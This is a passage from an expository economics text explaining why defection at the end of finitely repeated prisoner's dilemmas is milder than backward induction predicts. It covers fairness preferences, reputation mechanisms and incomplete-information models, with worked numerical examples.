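# Why endgame defection is milder than backward induction predicts

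## The backward induction argument and what it assumes

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Economists use it to model firms that could keep prices high together, or rival states that could both save on weapons. Such dealings usually continue for a while, and a player who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason to cooperate, because the partner can reward cooperation and punish defection later. If both players know which round is the last, however, that reason disappears under backward induction, which means solving the game from its last move back to its first, assuming a best choice at every step. The result is that both players defect from round one.

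Game theorists have been uneasy about this conclusion since they began studying the game. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. Flood and Dresher had set out to test the mathematician John Nash's idea of equilibrium, and Nash sent them comments on the result. One of his points, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), was that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

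### The payoffs

The table gives one player's payoff for each combination of moves. The traditional letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R (rescaled: 1) | S (rescaled: −ℓ) |
| Player defects | T (rescaled: 1 + g) | P (rescaled: 0) |

Experimenters pay in different currencies and amounts, so rescaling the payoffs to make mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection 0 makes their games easier to compare. Two numbers then describe the game. The extra gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − P)/(R − P) − 1, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). If T, R, P and S were originally 5, 3, 1 and 0, g would be 1 and ℓ would be one half.

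### Ten rounds, solved from the end

Take a game of ten rounds with g = ℓ = 1. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 10 each.

Nothing follows round 10, so only that round's payoffs count. If the partner cooperates, defection earns 2 and cooperation earns 1, while if the partner defects, the payoffs are 0 and −1. Defection earns one more either way, so both players defect.

The partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so a player in round 9 cannot earn goodwill by cooperating or avoid retaliation by not defecting. Only round 9's own payoffs matter, and they favor defection, as they did in round 10. With defection certain in rounds 9 and 10, the same reasoning applies to round 8, and then to each earlier round back to round 1. Both players therefore defect in all ten rounds and earn nothing.

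Permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other along the path that play actually takes. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must also be best replies from every other point in the game, including points that neither player expects to reach, which are the subject of much of the later debate.

The argument has a second form, which is easier to connect with how people play. A match is one complete run of the ten rounds with the same partner. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until somebody defects, then defects in every later round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) uses a family of threshold strategies built on grim trigger. A player with a threshold strategy chooses a round m before the match starts, plays grim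 trigger before round m, and defects from round m on even if nobody has defected yet. Setting m at 1 gives permanent defection. Setting it beyond the last round gives a conditional cooperator, who cooperates to the end as long as the partner does.

Suppose the partner's threshold is m. A player who defects first in some earlier round k collects 1 in each of the k − 1 rounds before it, then 1 + g, then nothing, for a total of k + g. That total grows with k, so the best choice is k = m − 1, the last round before the partner's threshold, which earns m − 1 + g. Defecting in the same round as the partner earns only m − 1, and still cooperating in round m earns m − 1 − ℓ.

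So the best reply to any threshold is the threshold one round earlier, which Embrey and colleagues call the building block of backward induction. In the ten-round example, a player facing a conditional cooperator should defect in round 10 and earn 11 points instead of 10. A partner who expects this should defect in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The first player to take each step gains g, but both players lose a round of cooperation once the other catches up. This spread of defection to earlier rounds is called unraveling. Two perfect reasoners would work through every step before the first move. Less perfect reasoners could reach the same result over many matches, by defecting a little sooner each time than their last partner did.

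### The premises

The logic is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find fault with a premise.

One assumption is that the last-round payoffs cover everything the players care about, including money, guilt, pride, and what the partner might tell other people afterwards. The players need not be selfish. But if defecting on a cooperative partner would trouble a player by more than g, then defection is worth less than 1 to that player, so the last round is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and the induction has no starting point.

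The argument also assumes that the stage game, the single game that the players repeat, has only one equilibrium. Since mutual defection is the only stable outcome in round 10, nothing that happens earlier can change it. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed that when a stage game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, players can make the good one in the last round conditional on good behavior in earlier rounds.

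The argument also assumes that the end date is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. If there is always some fixed chance of another round, no round is certain to be the last, and both players using grim trigger can be an equilibrium when that chance is high enough. Nash had noticed this too. Even small gaps in what the players know about each other's knowledge of the end date can matter.

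The most demanding premise is common knowledge of rationality. In round 10 of the ten-round game, a player needs to know only her own payoffs. In round 9 she must be sure that her partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so she has to know that he is rational. In round 8 she must be sure that he will defect in round 9. He defects then because he knows that she is rational, so she has to know that he knows it. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge about the other player, so the argument needs nine layers by round 1.

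### The chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten first clearly described what is odd about the backward induction argument in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

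In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter no one, so the chain shares there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. A manager with ordinary business sense would instead fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. If two price wars kept everyone out until the last three towns, the chain would earn 81.

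Selten found no mistake in the induction but still did not expect well-informed players to follow it. The paradox is that deterrence looks plausible but, as Trockel (1986) notes, has no support in the formal analysis of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one can explain cooperation by supposing that partners' payoffs change as they grow to like each other or feel bound by a shared habit of cooperation. Selten thought this kind of explanation was much less convincing for the chain store, where the behavior that seems sensible is aggressive. He looked instead to limits on rationality, and proposed that people make decisions at several levels, so they can see the rational solution to a problem and not act on it.

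### What to believe after an impossible move

One can doubt the induction without doubting anyone's ability to reason. Suppose the sixth competitor has watched the chain fight five price wars. According to the induction, she should enter, confident that the chain will share the market. But the same induction implies that the chain never fights, so it is unclear why she should still trust it.

The backward induction argument is easiest to see in the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised in 1981. Sugden (1991) uses a version with three moves. Player A can stop at once, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 so that B receives £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that A receives £10. Finally, A can stop, leaving both players £9 ahead, or pay another £1 to give B £10 more. At the last move A would stop, since £9 is better than £8. B, foreseeing that, would stop at the second move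 and keep £10 instead of £9. A, foreseeing that, stops immediately, because gaining nothing is better than losing £1. Rosenthal proposed that players should still reason backward, but assign probabilities to each other's later moves instead of treating them as certain.

If A pays the first pound anyway, B has to give up an assumption behind the proof that a rational A with the right beliefs about B would not pay. A may be irrational, or may think that B is. If B thinks the chance that A will pay again at the last move is above one in ten, her best choice is to pay too, since she gains 9 more if A pays and loses 1 if A stops. And if A expects B to reason this way, it was rational for A to pay the first pound. The backward induction argument therefore has to assume that B's estimate is at most one in ten. Sugden objects that a theory of rational play cannot justify this limit, because the estimate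 concerns what an irrational player would do.

Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made this objection in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). Philip Reny took a different approach in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (1992), imagining a book that tells anyone in any strategic situation what is rational and asking whether it could ever recommend something other than backward induction. His *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) shows that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible play of a game. After a long run of mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the induction still requires a player to be certain that the partner, who has never defected, will defect next.

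Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward induction outcome. Perfect information means that players move in turn and see every earlier move, so the theorem covers a prisoner's dilemma with alternating moves but not, strictly, the usual simultaneous one. The proof requires players to be rational even at points they know they will never reach, and critics objected to this requirement. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) called their argument unsound and showed that the result for the centipede holds without the requirement. If the last decision that play could reach were A's second move, B would know that A was going to stop there and would have stopped first. If it were B's move, A would have stopped before it. So A stops at once, and the proof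 never relies on how anyone would respond to an irrational move.

Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, found that Aumann's theorem and an opposite result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker are both correct. The results differ because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the phrase "if this point were reached" differently, particularly on whether a player who reaches that point may revise her opinion of the other. Ken Binmore, a persistent critic of Aumann's claim, later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that the claim can be justified by reinterpreting "knowledge". Aumann himself called his condition "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice", ideal in the sense of an ideal gas (quoted in Brandenburger, 2001, *The Power of Paradox*).

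Players can easily fall short of this ideal. In an example of Brandenburger's, again with three moves, both players are rational and each believes that the other is. But Ann thinks Bob sees an even chance that she will make a foolish last move. If Bob had that doubt, he would expect 4.5 from continuing and 4 from stopping. Ann therefore expects him to continue, so it is rational for her to bluff by passing up a sure 2 in the hope of 4.

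Early cooperation is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reasoned badly. In the last round, however, defection yields a higher payoff whatever a player believes about the partner, so the choice of belief revision theory makes no difference there.

### Milder in which sense

Backward induction predicts that everyone defects in every match from round 1. Actual defection can be later than this, say in round 9, or rarer, with some players never defecting on a cooperative partner, or both. The average cooperation rate may not distinguish the two patterns. In a ten-round game, it is 90 percent if all players cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and also if nine pairs in ten cooperate to the end and the tenth pair defects throughout. Doubts about what the partner knows or believes could explain why defection comes late, but not why some players never defect, because a player who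 understands the game and still cooperates in round 10 must care about something that the payoff table leaves out.

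## Theory: norms and reputations that make the last defection costly

A player might cooperate in the last round for two reasons that the payoff table leaves out. She may dislike getting ahead at her partner's expense, and people she will deal with later may hear that she defected.

### Aversion to unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, gave economists a simple formula for the dislike of unfairness. A player who earns x while her partner earns y has utility

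U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to her partner.

In the last round, mutual cooperation gives both players 1, with no gap between them. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g and leaves the partner with −ℓ, so the gap is 1 + g + ℓ and her utility is 1 + g − β(1 + g + ℓ). Cooperating is at least as good when

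β ≥ g / (1 + g + ℓ).

The threshold is 1/3 when g = ℓ = 1. It falls as ℓ rises, because defection then harms the partner more. When g = 1 and ℓ = 3, it is 1/5.

The same player still defects against a defector. She would lose ℓ by cooperating and also end up behind, while defecting gives her 0. Her best reply is therefore to do whatever her partner does. If both players are above the threshold, the last round has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) describes the resulting game as a coordination game. If only one player is above the threshold, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

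Unraveling therefore need not start. If both players have a β above 1/3, and both know this, they can play grim trigger for all ten rounds, and neither gains by defecting in any round, including the last. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the norm makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A fair-minded player also has to be quite sure that her partner will cooperate. Take α = 1 and β = 0.6, again with g = ℓ = 1. She gains 0.8 by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting, but loses 4 by cooperating with a defector, so she needs at least a five-in-six chance that he will cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6, 30 percent a β of 0.25 and 30 percent a β of 0. They chose these shares to fit the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection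 leaves both with nothing. With these shares, both players have a β above the threshold in only 16 percent of random pairs, and even a fair-minded player would defect on a stranger in a single round. Nine rounds of cooperation may reassure her, although a selfish partner could have been imitating a fair one.

Cooperation is even more fragile in groups, because one free rider can discourage everyone else from contributing. In the repeated group experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing to the common pot in the final period. When experimenters let group members pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions, about 80 percent contributed everything in the final period.

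Aversion to being behind explains the difference. Suppose that after the last round a player can give up c to take 1 from her partner. If he has defected on her, each unit she takes narrows the gap by 1 − c, so she punishes him whenever c is below α/(1 + α), which is one half when α = 1. At c = 0.2, she would take 3.75 from him and close the gap completely. He would end up with −1.75, whereas cooperating would have given him 1. A selfish player who expects this punishment cooperates in the last round, so one player's norm can restrain another who does not share it.

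These calculations compare the players' earnings in each round separately. Oechssler (2011), in *Finitely repeated games with social preferences*, objects that players take home their total earnings, so a gap in one round can cancel a gap in another. In his example, one person chooses between taking 100, giving 100 to another person, and splitting the money so that each gets 40. Someone who likes equality may choose the split if the choice comes only once. If it comes twice, taking 100 in one round and giving 100 in the other leaves each person with 100, instead of the 80 they would get from splitting both times.

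After nine rounds of mutual cooperation the totals are equal, so the threshold of 1/3 still holds. But a player who defected on her partner in round 9 enters round 10 ahead by 3. If she expects him to defect in round 10 and her β is above 1/3, she would rather cooperate, which evens the totals, than defect too. So mutual defection in round 10 is not certain even after one player has defected in round 9.

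### Rewards and punishments within the game

Making the better of two possible endings depend on good behavior also helps in earlier rounds. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, for any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what she could secure on her own, a long enough game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs close to it. With two players, it is enough that each has two stage-game equilibria that give her different payoffs. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later gave the exact conditions.

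A small example with selfish players adds a third move, "fight", to the ten-round game with g = ℓ = 1. Both players get −3 if only one fights and −2 if both fight. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, worth 0 to each. Mutual fighting is now another, since a player who stops while the other keeps fighting gets −3 instead of −2.

The players can then cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, with the understanding that if either defects earlier, both will defect through round 9 and fight in round 10. A player who defects in round 9 gains 1 but loses 2 in round 10, so both cooperate through round 9. Defection can therefore come late even if the players are neither fair-minded nor confused.

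The scheme's weakness is that fighting hurts both players. After a defection in round 9, both would do better to ignore it and take 0 each, so a player who expects to persuade her partner to do that has little to fear from defecting.

Selfish players cannot use this method in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) explain in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* that the only equilibrium already gives each player the least her partner can hold her to, so neither can threaten further punishment. Two players who dislike inequality can threaten it, because their last round can end in cooperation, worth 1, or defection, worth 0.

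### Guilt, fairness, habit and loyalty

Duffy and Muñoz-García call β "guilt", but several motives could stop a player from defecting on a cooperator, and they lead to different predictions. Aversion to inequality depends only on the players' payoffs. It would deter defection just as much if a computer had made the partner's cooperative move, and multiplying all the payoffs by a hundred would not change the threshold.

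Fairness can also mean returning kindness, an idea that the economist Matthew Rabin formalized. In that case it matters that the partner chose to cooperate. *Fairness in Repeated Games* assumes that such motives have the most influence when little money is involved. Under that assumption, players may cooperate in every round of a finite prisoner's dilemma if each round is worth little, even when the whole match is worth a lot.

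Guilt in the everyday sense comes from letting somebody down, so a player should feel less of it toward a partner who expected the defection. A player who cooperates out of habit does not weigh the payoffs, so raising g should make little difference to her, at least until she has played enough matches to notice what she could gain by defecting in the last round.

Players may also develop a taste for cooperation during the match. In one model by Milchtaich and Weiss, players start out selfish, and each round of unbroken cooperation makes them care less about their own payoff and more about the average payoff of the pair. The weight on a player's own payoff in round t is s^(t−1), where s is between 0 and 1, and the rest of the weight goes to the average. A single defection makes both players selfish again.

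With g = ℓ = 1, defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 2 and the pair an average of 0.5. Cooperating in round 10 is then worthwhile if the weight on one's own payoff has fallen to 1/3 or less. This requires s to be at most about 0.885, which means each round of cooperation must reduce that weight by at least roughly 12 percent.

Milchtaich and Weiss prove that in this model, when the number of rounds is fixed, cooperation that is worthwhile in the first and last rounds is also worthwhile in between. The middle rounds need a proof because players then have less future cooperation to lose than at the start and less attachment to each other than at the end. The result can fail in a second model, where players gradually learn whether defection benefits them and the match may stop early. In their example, which has up to 40 rounds, defection is slightly better than cooperation only in round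 15, but that is enough to rule out cooperation in the earlier rounds.

The evidence cited for acquired loyalty comes from a 15-round laboratory labor market run by Brown and colleagues. Firms could rehire workers who had made an effort. In the last round, workers had no job left to protect, yet those who had been with the same firm longer still worked harder. The finding fits the model, but firms had kept the workers who tried hard, and those workers may have been more conscientious from the start.

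### When other people find out

Reputation can restrain a player who has no such feelings. Let V be the value of the later dealings she would lose if others learned of her defection, q the chance that they learn of it, and δ the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. The expected cost of defecting is δqV, so she defects in the last round only if

g > δqV.

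With g = 1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, V must exceed about 2.2 to deter her from defecting, slightly more than the payoff from two future rounds of mutual cooperation.

Norms and reputation can also work together. A player who dislikes inequality defects on a cooperator only if g − β(1 + g + ℓ) > δqV. With g = ℓ = 1, a β of 0.25 is too low to prevent defection by itself, but it reduces the net gain from defecting from 1 to 0.25. A V of about 0.56 is then enough to prevent defection.

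It is harder to explain why V should be positive. If the later dealings also end on a known date, and everyone involved is selfish and reasons backward, they will all defect regardless of what they have heard about each other, so V is zero. For V to be positive, someone must still have a reason to act on a player's reputation after the match. Economists have described three arrangements that give people such a reason.

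#### Organizations with overlapping members

In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) studied organizations that last indefinitely even though each member stays for a limited time. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle use a version of his model in which members decide each period whether to work for the group.

Imagine ten members, each in a different year of a ten-year career. Working for a year costs a member 5 and gives each of the ten members, including the worker, 1. In a single year, each member would rather shirk, although all would be better off if everyone worked. Suppose the custom is to work for nine years and shirk in the tenth, and that if anyone shirks early, everyone stops working for good.

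In her tenth year, a member gets 9 from her colleagues' work if she shirks but nets only 5 if she works, so she shirks. In her ninth year, working gives her 9 − 5 = 4 now and 9 next year, a total of 13, while shirking gives her 8 now and nothing afterward. She therefore works, and in earlier years she has even more to lose by shirking.

She still shirks in year ten, as she would in the ordinary game. But her colleagues are younger and still have careers ahead of them, and they will work that year only if she has kept to the custom. That gives her a reason to work in year nine and stops the unraveling. Her shirking in the final year doesn't set off the punishment, because everybody expected it. Cremer's model therefore predicts defection at the end of each career, while the organization has no last round.

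If the cost of work rises from 5 to 9.5, the longest working career that the custom can support falls from nine years to two. A group in which nobody ever works is also an equilibrium.

The theory has little experimental support. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compares two-person organizations that replace one member at a time with others that replace both at once, and reports "at best weak support" for the idea that overlap increases cooperation. Newcomers to the overlapping organizations did respond to how earlier members had behaved, as the theory requires, but this did not raise cooperation much.

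#### Names that can be sold

David Kreps proposed in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) that a firm's name can carry its reputation from one owner to the next. An owner who is about to retire then has a reason to protect that reputation, because a buyer who will benefit from it will pay more for the firm. In the condition above, the sale price takes the place of V.

*The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis 2001) models how being able to sell a business's name affects its owner's effort. Each seller is active for two periods. Customers pay in advance and can see only the record attached to the seller's name. Some sellers are reliably good, while opportunistic ones choose how hard to work. If sellers can't sell their names, an opportunistic seller makes no effort in her last period. If they can, a success raises the price of her name by the same amount as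 it would have raised her fees had she stayed in business, so sellers in their last period have the same incentive to work as those in their first.

She still needs a buyer for her name. In the final period of the basic model, no later generation exists to take it over, so opportunistic sellers again make no effort. The sale may also need to be hidden from customers. In Tadelis (1999), *What's in a Name?*, names always find buyers when customers cannot see changes of ownership. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* warns that the market can collapse when customers can see them.

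Economists disagree about how much good trading names does. Filipovich (2000) found that, in several economies with a finite number of overlapping generations, it did not improve the quality of what people sold and could make outcomes worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that sellers who discount the future are worse off when they can trade names, because they earn less for good performance while still in business.

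In *Something to Prove* (Bar-Isaac 2004), the buyers come from inside the firm. A senior with an established reputation has no credible reason to work hard when she works alone. If she hires juniors whose ability is uncertain, she has a reason to care about the firm's reputation, because she hopes to sell the firm to them.

#### Dealings in several markets

The same two firms may also meet in more than one market, a case B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analyzed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990). If one market closes on a known date while another stays open, a firm can punish a defection in the closing market by ending cooperation in the open one. The victim does the punishing, so q is 1.

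The temptation to defect is larger too. A firm that expects to lose cooperation in the market that stays open will defect there at the same time, so it compares the combined gain from both markets with the future value of cooperation in the open one. Suppose g is 1 in each market and cooperation in the open market is worth 1 per period indefinitely, with δ = 0.9. By defecting in both markets, the firm would gain 2 but lose future cooperation worth 9, so it cooperates in the closing market to the end.

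Meeting in several markets does not always help firms cooperate. Bernheim and Whinston showed that if the firms and the markets are identical and unit costs do not depend on scale, a second market doubles both the gain from defecting and the punishment, so cooperation is no easier to sustain. A second market helps when one of the two has more future value than is needed to sustain cooperation there. If both markets close on the same day, neither has any future value at that point, and cooperation unravels again.

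### How to tell a norm from a reputation

The two explanations make different predictions when nobody else can find out what a player did. In that case q = 0, so δqV is zero however valuable her later dealings are, but her dislike of harming her partner is unchanged. Reputation therefore can't explain why someone cooperates in an anonymous last round if she understands the payoffs and believes the round is anonymous.

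Defection in the same round is harder to interpret, because a fair-minded player also defects if she thinks her partner will. A better test lets her move second, after she has seen him cooperate, so that she doesn't have to guess. She then cooperates if her β is above the threshold, whereas a player who cares only about reputation defects. The first mover's choice is less informative because, as Fehr and Schmidt point out, even a selfish person should cooperate if he expects the second mover to do the same.

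Raising q while holding the payoffs fixed shows how much reputation adds. Outside the laboratory, where dealings are rarely anonymous, differences in V can serve the same purpose. An owner who retires with no buyer for the business has little reason to protect her reputation. If reputation kept her honest, we would expect her to treat her last customers worse than a retiring owner who is about to sell would.

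## Theory: doubt about the other player and limits on calculation

A player may cooperate for most of a match even if she cares only about her own earnings and nobody outside the match will learn what she did. To explain this, game theorists have kept the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and dropped another premise of the backward induction argument, such as common knowledge that both players are rational or of when the match ends. In most of these theories, selfish players still defect in the last round.

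### A small chance of tit for tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) adds one player's doubt about the other to the standard game. Column is selfish and rational. She believes that Row is probably selfish and rational too, but that there is a small chance he can only play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. In a long match, this doubt makes both players cooperate in most rounds, even if Row is in fact selfish.

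The proof starts with what happens if Row reveals that he is selfish. A tit-for-tat player always copies his partner's last move, so if Row does anything else, both players know from then on that he is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, and both earn nothing in them. So if Column defects, a selfish Row defects in the next round, because cooperating would lose him money and reveal his type.

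Column can also guarantee herself a minimum expected payoff. If n rounds remain and she cooperated in the previous round, she can keep cooperating until Row first defects, then defect in every round after that. She gets n if he plays tit for tat and loses at most ℓ if he is selfish, so her expected payoff is at least pn − ℓ. If she defected in the previous round, she must first cooperate while he retaliates, and her minimum falls to p(n − 1) − 2ℓ.

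Row can secure almost as much by playing tit for tat himself. He then answers each run of defections with an equally long one, so his total never falls more than 1 + g + ℓ below hers. His total is therefore at least p(n − 1) − 3ℓ − (1 + g).

Now suppose Column has just cooperated and Row is thinking of defecting. He would get at most 1 + g, and nothing afterward. If he imitates tit for tat instead, he loses at most ℓ in this round and can then count on at least p(n − 2) − 3ℓ − (1 + g). Imitation is certain to be better when

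n > 2 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ)/p.

With g = ℓ = 1, the right-hand side is 2 + 8/p. If p is 0.1, a selfish Row imitates tit for tat while more than 82 rounds remain.

Until then, Column faces tit for tat whichever type Row is. She may still defect occasionally, but he will copy her, and she ends up with less than if she had kept cooperating. Since she could have cooperated throughout this phase, there is a limit to how many such losses she will accept. Adding her early defections, his replies and all the rounds after the imitation phase, Kreps and colleagues find that the number of rounds in which anyone defects is at most

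2 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ)/p + 2 × [2 + (2 + 2g + 5ℓ)/p] / min(1, 1 + ℓ − g).

The formula requires g to be less than 1 + ℓ, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. With g = ℓ = 1 and p = 0.1, at most 82 + 184 = 266 rounds contain a defection, however long the match is. In a match of a thousand rounds, both players therefore cooperate in at least 734.

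This limit holds in every sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available from each point onward, given beliefs that she revises sensibly as she watches her partner. If we also exclude equilibria when both players would prefer another one, nobody defects until 3 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ)/p rounds remain, which is 83 in the example.

The actual rounds of defection may be far fewer than the formula from Kreps and colleagues allows. They give the case g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and p = 1, in which Row is certain to play tit for tat. The formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but Column would defect only in the last one.

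#### Why defection returns near the end

Kreps and colleagues did not work out the final rounds, which they describe as very complex, but the last two rounds of a ten-round match show the difficulty. In round 10 both selfish players defect, so a selfish Row has no reputation to protect in round 9 and defects then too. Column can exploit a tit-for-tat partner only once, either in round 9 or in round 10. If she waits until round 10, she gains 1 if Row plays tit for tat and loses ℓ if he is selfish. She therefore cooperates in round 9 only if she thinks the chance that he plays tit for tat is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ), or one half when ℓ = 1.

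If she started with an estimate of 0.1 that Row was a tit-for-tat player, and a selfish Row always imitated tit for tat through round 8, his cooperation would not change her estimate. She would then defect in round 9, and he would have had no reason to cooperate in round 8. Her estimate can rise to one half only if selfish players sometimes defect earlier, because then a partner who has not yet defected is more likely to be a tit-for-tat player. Near the end, selfish players therefore randomize between cooperating and defecting, so cooperation breaks down at different points in different matches.

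#### What Column has to suspect

Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row is not sure that she knows. He then plays tit for tat until near the end, hoping to deceive her, and she acts as if deceived because she profits from it too. Kreps and colleagues show that the same result holds if Row knows that she knows but she is unsure that he does, and that further layers can be added in the same way. Cooperation requires only that Row's selfishness is not common knowledge.

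It is still odd to suspect a partner of playing tit for tat. In round 10, a tit-for-tat player cooperates if his partner cooperated in round 9 and defects if she did not, even if he is certain that she is about to defect. Someone who adds up the payoffs from each round would have no reason to treat the two cases differently, whatever those payoffs were. It is more natural to suspect that the partner enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates, like the fair-minded players in Fehr and Schmidt's theory.

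Kreps and colleagues also analyzed doubt about whether the other player is fair-minded, and the result is weaker. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is fair-minded, cooperating until the last few rounds is an equilibrium. Defecting throughout is also an equilibrium, because even two fair-minded players defect if each expects the other to. Cooperation also requires doubt about both players, because if everyone knows that one of them is selfish, the only equilibrium is permanent defection.

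### The choice of type

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that the possible outcomes depend heavily on exactly what the players suspect. Their result covers any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on her. However small the chance of meeting an odd partner, there is a kind of oddness for which a long enough match has an equilibrium with average payoffs close to that pair.

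In the simplest version of their argument, the odd type follows a fixed pattern of moves until somebody departs from it, and then defects for good. Suppose that the pattern is mutual cooperation, that g = ℓ = 1, and that each player has a one-in-ten chance of being odd. With n rounds left, a selfish player who defects gets at most 2 from the remaining rounds. If she instead cooperates until her partner defects, she gets at least 0.1n − 0.9 on average, so she cooperates while more than 29 rounds remain.

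But the pattern could just as well have Column cooperate in every round while Row defects in every third. Row would then average 4/3 per round and Column only 1/3. Column would accept this in a long enough match, since her alternative is to earn nothing.

So doubt about the partner's rationality predicts very little by itself, because the prediction depends mostly on which odd type the theorist chooses. Fudenberg and Maskin answer that one can still argue about which types are plausible, and reject an equilibrium that depends on an implausible one. Conditional cooperation is a reasonable candidate because it follows from familiar motives such as fairness, and experiments can measure how common it is.

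### Ten rounds with many conditional cooperators

The limits that Kreps and colleagues proved don't restrict play in a ten-round match. With g = ℓ = 1, their formula allows defection in the last 3 + 8/p rounds, which is 11 even when p is 1. If conditional cooperators are common, however, we can work out a short match directly. The following calculation is our own and uses ten rounds and g = ℓ = 1, the payoffs in a laboratory experiment by Mao and colleagues.

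Suppose 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators and everyone else cooperates before round m and defects from then on. A selfish player who knows this can defect one round earlier, in round m − 1. Whoever her partner is, she earns 1 in each of the first m − 2 rounds and 2 in round m − 1, for a total of m.

She could instead wait until round 10 to defect. With a conditional cooperator, she then earns 9 + 2 = 11. With a selfish partner, if m is below 10, she earns m − 1 before he defects and loses 1 in round m, for a total of m − 2. Her average is then 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × (m − 2). If m is 10, she and the selfish partner defect together, so she earns 9 with him and her average is 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.8.

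| Everyone else defects from | Defect one round earlier | Defect in the same round | Wait until round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Round 9 | 9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Round 8 | 8 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Round 7 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Unraveling begins in the usual way. When other selfish players defect from round 10 or round 9, a selfish player gains by defecting one round before them. When they defect from round 8, waiting until round 10 is just as good as defecting one round before them, and when they defect from round 7, waiting is better. Unraveling stops there because waiting loses her little if her partner is selfish, but brings her several more rounds of cooperation and a last-round gain if her partner is a conditional cooperator.

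More generally, if the share of conditional cooperators is p, waiting until the last round beats defecting one round before the others when the number of rounds from m to the end is greater than

(g + ℓ)(1 − p)/p.

This is 3 when p is 0.4 and 8 when p is 0.2. Unraveling can also go further when g or ℓ is higher.

Selfish players would not all start defecting in the same round. If they are limited to threshold strategies, their choices are in equilibrium when 20 percent of the whole population defect from round 8, 30 percent from round 9 and 10 percent from round 10. Each of these groups then averages 8.6 points per match, while a player who defected from round 7 would get only 8. Conditional cooperators average 8.1, half a point less than the selfish players, because they don't defect first.

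Suppose instead that all the selfish players defect from round 1. A newcomer who does the same earns 2 from a conditional cooperator and nothing from anyone else, for an average of 2p. If she cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10, she earns 11 from a conditional cooperator and loses 1 to anyone else, for an average of 11p − (1 − p) = 12p − 1. This is better than 2p if p exceeds 10 percent. In a match of a hundred rounds, the threshold is only 1 percent. The longer the match, the smaller the share of conditional cooperators needed to prevent permanent defection.

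### Settling for nearly the best

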